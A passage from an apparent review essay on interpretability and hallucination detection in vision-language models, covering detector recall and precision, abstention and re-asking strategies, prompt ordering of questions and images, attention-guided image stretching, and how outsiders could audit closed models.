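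These criteria would have exposed most of the weaknesses in the triage study, and the grey-image test is a good example of the second criterion. But better evaluation may also confirm that the methods don't work well. Orgad and colleagues themselves cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models, and SteerScope gave a similar result for prompting. Orgad and colleagues' optimism therefore depends partly on problems where prompting can't replace interpretability, such as checking a model for a hidden backdoor that testing its answers may never trigger.

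They also defend exploratory research with no immediate use. Their main example is the finding that feed-forward layers act somewhat like a memory that stores facts, which later helped inspire editing methods such as ROME. Hase and colleagues' results complicate this example. ROME worked, but tracing didn't predict which layer to edit, and researchers found that feed-forward weights were a better target than attention weights by trying both. The finding about memory may still have been necessary, since it gave people a reason to build ROME. We can't know whether they would have built it otherwise, so the "would not have taken otherwise" condition is hard to apply to this kind of influence.

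Another weakness of the defence is that any finding might become useful one day. Orgad and colleagues partly address this by asking researchers to state what problem they eventually hope to solve, who could act on the result, and what that person would do differently. Researchers can answer these questions in an exploratory paper before anyone has built the application, and readers can later check whether it appeared.

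### The need for open weights

Orgad and colleagues point out that concern about the most powerful models motivates much of this research, but those models are often proprietary, so outside researchers can't apply most of its methods to them.

Nguyen and colleagues could test Gemini 3.1 Pro only by sending it questions, so they had no hidden states to compare with its answers. Gemini rejected 94.0% of the false visual details, far more than most of the open models did, but answered only 50.2% of the ordinary visual questions correctly. They present this as evidence that the gap between hidden states and answers extends to proprietary models, but the results show only that Gemini rejects too many true premises, which could come from weak perception, a general tendency to reject, or both.

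The developer of a proprietary model doesn't face this barrier. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. Outside researchers can study an open model instead and hope that the result carries over to the proprietary one. Liao and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found the same three patterns for left/right, above/below and depth across fourteen models from six families. But the reversed use of depth emerged only as models in a family grew, so a study of the smallest models would have missed it. The largest model they studied had 27 billion parameters.

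A customer can run the grey-image test without access to the weights, but the test can't identify which layer or component to repair. Regulators may need assurance that a dangerous mechanism is absent, but Orgad and colleagues describe that kind of verification as largely unsolved even for models whose weights are public.

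## Acting on the diagnosis without editing hidden states

Even when no edit reliably corrects a model's answers, a detector may be able to use the model's hidden states to warn users which answers are likely to be wrong. Tracing how the model gets from image to answer can also suggest a better way to arrange the prompt or prepare the image, or show a developer which part of the model to retrain. These uses avoid the side effects of steering but have other drawbacks, including false alarms.

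### What a warning is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers (its recall) and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones (its false alarm rate). It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, 135 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{40}{40+95}\approx 30\%$$

If the model had made 200 mistakes, the same detector would have flagged 160 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, for a precision of 67%. Precision on a hard benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a system that makes fewer mistakes. The AUC is unaffected by the error rate, but it doesn't show how many warnings will be false.

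### How well detectors work

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) predict errors before the model writes anything. They had GPT-4 judge eight open-weight models' answers to 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, then trained small probes on 80% of the questions. Probes on the last token's final hidden state reached an AUC of 0.90–0.94 on the remaining questions for seven models and 0.61 for FastVLM. For those seven, the probes caught 57–80% of the hallucinations, and 49–57% of the flagged answers were hallucinations. The researchers chose the thresholds on the test questions, so these percentages are somewhat optimistic.

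Gemma 3 hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. Its probe had a recall of 71% and a precision of 57%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 6%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the precision would fall to about 37% if the model hallucinated on only 5% of the questions.

Part of the AUC may also come from recognising hard types of question. On average, the models hallucinated on 47% of questions about video sequences but only 7% of questions about attributes, so a probe could do well by flagging anything about video. In Qwen2.5-VL, the AUC was already 0.86 at the earliest layer tested, compared with 0.92 at the best one. On the video questions alone, the average AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing, although the dataset had only 170 such questions.

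VIB-Probe, a detector from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reads the outputs of every attention head. It compresses them with a penalty on how much information it keeps, which should discard details that predict errors only in the training data. In four models, its AUC was 0.94–0.97 on POPE and 0.83–0.90 on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions in which experts marked the errors. On captions of COCO photographs, its AUC was only 0.73–0.77.

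The POPE test probably contained far more errors than ordinary use would. Zhang and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve. For a detector that guesses at random, this area equals the share of answers labelled as hallucinations. On distorted pictures, a simple uncertainty measure performed close to chance, with an area of 0.53, so about half of the answers must have had that label. Yet LLaVA-1.5 gets over 80% of POPE questions right. Either the researchers balanced the test set, or the labels marked something other than wrong answers.

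A detector that uses internal states should also outperform one that uses only the output probabilities. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* compares the two. Its detector, CADMP, measures how much attention shifts between neighbouring layers, then greys out the most attended parts of the picture and checks how far the answer's probability falls. On captions, its AUC was 0.83–0.87 in three models, compared with 0.62–0.73 for the entropy of the output probabilities (how spread out they are). On POPE, which asks yes/no questions, both methods scored 0.81–0.83, so the internal signals hardly helped.

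### Moving a detector to new data

CADMP performed worse when its training and test data came from different datasets. On LLaVA-1.5, its AUC on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs, was 0.95 when it was trained on VOC and 0.87 when it was trained on POPE. Its AUC on POPE was 0.81 when it was trained on POPE and 0.75 when it was trained on VOC. Entropy scored 0.86 on VOC and 0.81 on POPE, so CADMP trained on the other dataset was barely better than entropy on VOC and worse on POPE.

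Zhang and colleagues found that a plain hidden-state probe trained on one part of POPE performed 32.4% worse on M-HalDetect. VIB-Probe did better, but it also lost accuracy when the researchers rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of the POPE images. Its AUC on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.89, while the plain probe's fell from 0.95 to 0.77.

A detector can also lose accuracy when applied to a new model. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on responses to 5,000 COCO pictures, using the attention patterns in the words leading up to each object. When they applied it to another model, its AUC fell from above 0.90 to between 0.80 and 0.86, and it raised false alarms on about 34% of normal cases. At that rate, it would flag 323 correct answers in the example of 1,000.

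HALMES may also partly detect a word's position in the caption. One of its inputs is the average attention to each word written so far, which tends to fall as the text grows because more words share the attention. Hallucinated objects often come late in a caption, and Hu and colleagues widened the gap in position between real and hallucinated objects by discarding the real objects that followed the first hallucinated one. Testing a detector given only the word's position would show how much this matters.

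Scores from different papers are hard to compare. An earlier detector, DHCP, has an AUC of 0.95 on POPE with LLaVA-1.5 in the VIB-Probe paper and 0.61 in the CADMP paper.

### What to do with a flagged answer

The table continues the example of 1,000 answers. It assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes, and that asking the model again corrects half of the flagged errors but makes a tenth of the flagged correct answers wrong.

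| Response to the 135 flags | Questions answered | Wrong answers left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1,000 | 50 | None |
| Abstain | 865 | 10 | 95 correct answers withheld |
| Ask again | 1,000 | About 40 | 135 more requests |
| Human review | 1,000 | 10 | 135 checks |

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes abstaining as a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the average loss on those answers. Here, coverage is 86.5% and the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%.

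When questions are harder, a system has to abstain much more often to keep its error rate low. *SIEVES* (2026) tests a method that scores visual evidence, using a model that was right 51.3% of the time. To keep the error rate among its answers at 10%, the system could answer only 9.9% of the questions. Using the model's output probabilities instead, it could answer 0.2%, while a perfect error detector would have let it answer 57%.

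Asking again works only if the second request differs from the first, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt. It must also correct more answers than it spoils. Even a mediocre detector can make a risky correction worthwhile by limiting which answers the system asks about again. The flagged answers include 95 correct ones and 40 errors, so the share of errors corrected must be at least 2.4 times the share of correct answers spoiled. If the system asked again about all 1,000 answers, the first share would have to be 19 times the second.

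Hu and colleagues use their detector this way, applying contrastive decoding only where the risk looks high, and report better results than from applying it at every word. But contrastive decoding often does worse than no intervention, so using it less often could help even if the detector chose the words at random. Comparing the detector with a random trigger that fires equally often would test this.

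A model can also check its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on text only. When a 7B Qwen model answered only the 80% of ARC-Challenge questions with the highest average word probability, its error rate was 36.9%. Ranking the answers by the model's own verification instead lowered the rate to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, verification lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but summing the log-probabilities gave 37.5% without a second request to the model.

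For questions about pictures, the second request can put the image at a different position in the prompt. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) studied models that choose from listed options without generating text. Moving the image to the end of the prompt changed 41.0% of the choices and lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. Averaging the probabilities from two earlier positions was at least as accurate as putting the image first.

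Human review leaves the fewest errors without withholding any answers. The detector reduces the work from about 20 checks per error found to 3.4. But seven in ten flagged answers will be correct, which may make reviewers careless, and the ten errors the detector missed reach users without a warning. Kogilathota and colleagues also suggest sending risky questions to a stronger model. Their probe takes 10–15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time to generate a typical answer.

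### Repeating the question

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* that putting the question before the image usually makes answers worse, even though it lets the image tokens attend to the question, which should help. They traced the cause in Qwen3-VL-8B.

When the question came first, the image tokens' hidden states shifted towards concepts in the question, but the last token's attention to the question peaked at 0.07, compared with 0.15 when the question came last. The researchers then used attention knockout on 250 yes/no examples to block the last token's access to either the question or the image. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, while blocking the question had almost no effect. They conclude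 that the last token barely attends to a question that comes before hundreds of image tokens.

Salazar and colleagues' work suggests another explanation. If the question comes before the picture, the question's tokens can't collect visual information, which closes the text-mediated pathway. The knockout results fit this too, since they show that the last token depends directly on the image. On either account, repeating the question after the picture should help.

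The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B as percentages. NaturalBench and Winoground group related examples, and the model fails a group if it makes a single mistake. VQAv2 uses open-ended questions.

| Prompt | NaturalBench | Winoground | POPE | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 | 22.3 | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Image, question | 35.1 | 31.8 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 | 37.5 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
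| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 | 40.3 | 88.9 | 83.8 |

Most developers already recommend putting the image first, so "image, question" is the baseline. Compared with that, repeating the question helped only on Winoground, by 5.7 points. It made no difference on NaturalBench and slightly lowered the other two scores. Repeating the image as well gave larger gains but doubled the prompt's length and nearly quadrupled the attention computation needed to process it.

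Other controls support the idea that the question has to be near the answer. On NaturalBench, the score stayed at 28.1% or below when padding or extra copies of the image were added to the question-first prompt. Replacing the second question with a short cue gave a score of 29.2%, well below the 35.0% from the full question.

This explanation doesn't fully account for Gemma-3-27B's results. The model did equally well with the question first or last, so it didn't have the fault that repetition is meant to correct. Yet repeating both the image and the question raised its Winoground score from 20.8% to 31.8%. Some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps the second pass over the image. Testing a prompt with two copies of the image followed by one question would help separate the effects.

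### Enlarging the part that matters

Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Distortion*, use the model's attention to decide how to stretch the picture. Their method, AttWarp, first runs the model normally and records how much attention each part of the picture receives in one layer. It adds up the attention $A_{ij}$ in each column and gives the column a share of the picture's width $W$ to match:

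$$\text{new width of column } j = W\,\frac{\sum_i A_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_i A_{ik}}$$

The method does the same for the rows, then runs the model on the stretched picture. Suppose four vertical strips of equal width receive 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of the attention, and the banana is in the third. That strip grows from 25% of the width to 60%, while the outer strips shrink to 10% each. The banana then covers more of the encoder's patches, and the rest of the scene stays visible at lower resolution.

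The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original picture, the original plus a crop chosen using attention, and the stretched picture. TextVQA and DocVQA require reading, and GQA has questions about objects and their relations.

| Model | Picture | TextVQA | DocVQA | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 49.3 | 18.1 | 60.5 | 85.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | With crop | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.9 | 87.0 |
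| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Stretched | 58.1 | 25.5 | 63.7 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 81.0 | 77.3 | 62.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | With crop | 83.8 | 82.5 | 60.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Stretched | 84.7 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 87.4 |

Cropping alone accounts for most of the improvement on the reading tasks. Stretching has a clearer advantage on GQA, where a crop may lose the relation between an object and its surroundings. On POPE, stretching beats cropping by only 0.5–0.7 points, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models said less often that absent objects were present.

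AttWarp depends on the model attending to roughly the right place. On TextVQA, the most attended point was inside the annotated region in 37.4% of cases, and in 42.4% after AttWarp stretched the image. The method can still help when that point is wrong, because it uses the total attention in each row and column. In a sample of 150 questions, it reduced errors about small details from 12 to 3 but hallucinations only from 12 to 9. Enlarging the blue banana may not change the answer if the model already attends to it and still answers from its prior.

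Dalal and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the stretching directly from the picture and question. The network avoids the extra run of the main model and uses about a third as much computation as the cropping method. On LLaVA-1.5, it scored 57.2% on TextVQA and 87.4% on POPE, close to the full method's scores.

### Retraining the faulty part

Fu and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, is the clearest example of a training repair tested against a control. Tuning the language model usually helped most, as their diagnosis had predicted.

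Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) applied training to the question-order fault in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*. They found the same drop in accuracy when the question came first. According to Abhinandan and colleagues, Gupta and Gandelsman used activation patching to trace the drop to a narrow group of middle layers, then closed the gap by updating the model. The method needs no labelled answers because both orders of the same question should produce the same result. Moving the question requires no training, so retraining is worthwhile mainly where users or software have to put the question first.

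Abhinandan and colleagues suggest mixing both orders during instruction tuning to prevent the fault, but they didn't test this. Gemma 3, the only one of their five models without the fault, lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions. It is also the largest of the five, so the comparison doesn't show whether this design is why it lacks the fault.

### What an outsider can check

A customer of a closed model can move or repeat the question in the prompt and count how many answers improve. Stretching the picture requires attention weights, but in principle the customer could get these from an open model and send the stretched picture to the closed one. Abhinandan and colleagues tested only open models, so the customer would still need to test which prompt order works best on a closed model.

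An outsider can't run a detector such as VIB-Probe on a closed model, but could still audit the developer's detector if the developer disclosed which answers it flagged. The auditor would send the model questions about pictures, with known answers, and count the errors the detector caught and its false alarms. The test set would have to be large, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 questions. A recall of 80% measured on those 50 errors would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

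Developers could report these figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. We have not checked whether any frontier developer's 2026 system card reports internal monitoring of image inputs. To show that such monitoring works, a developer would need to report the detector's recall and false alarm rate, along with the model's error rate, all measured on images unlike those used to train the detector.
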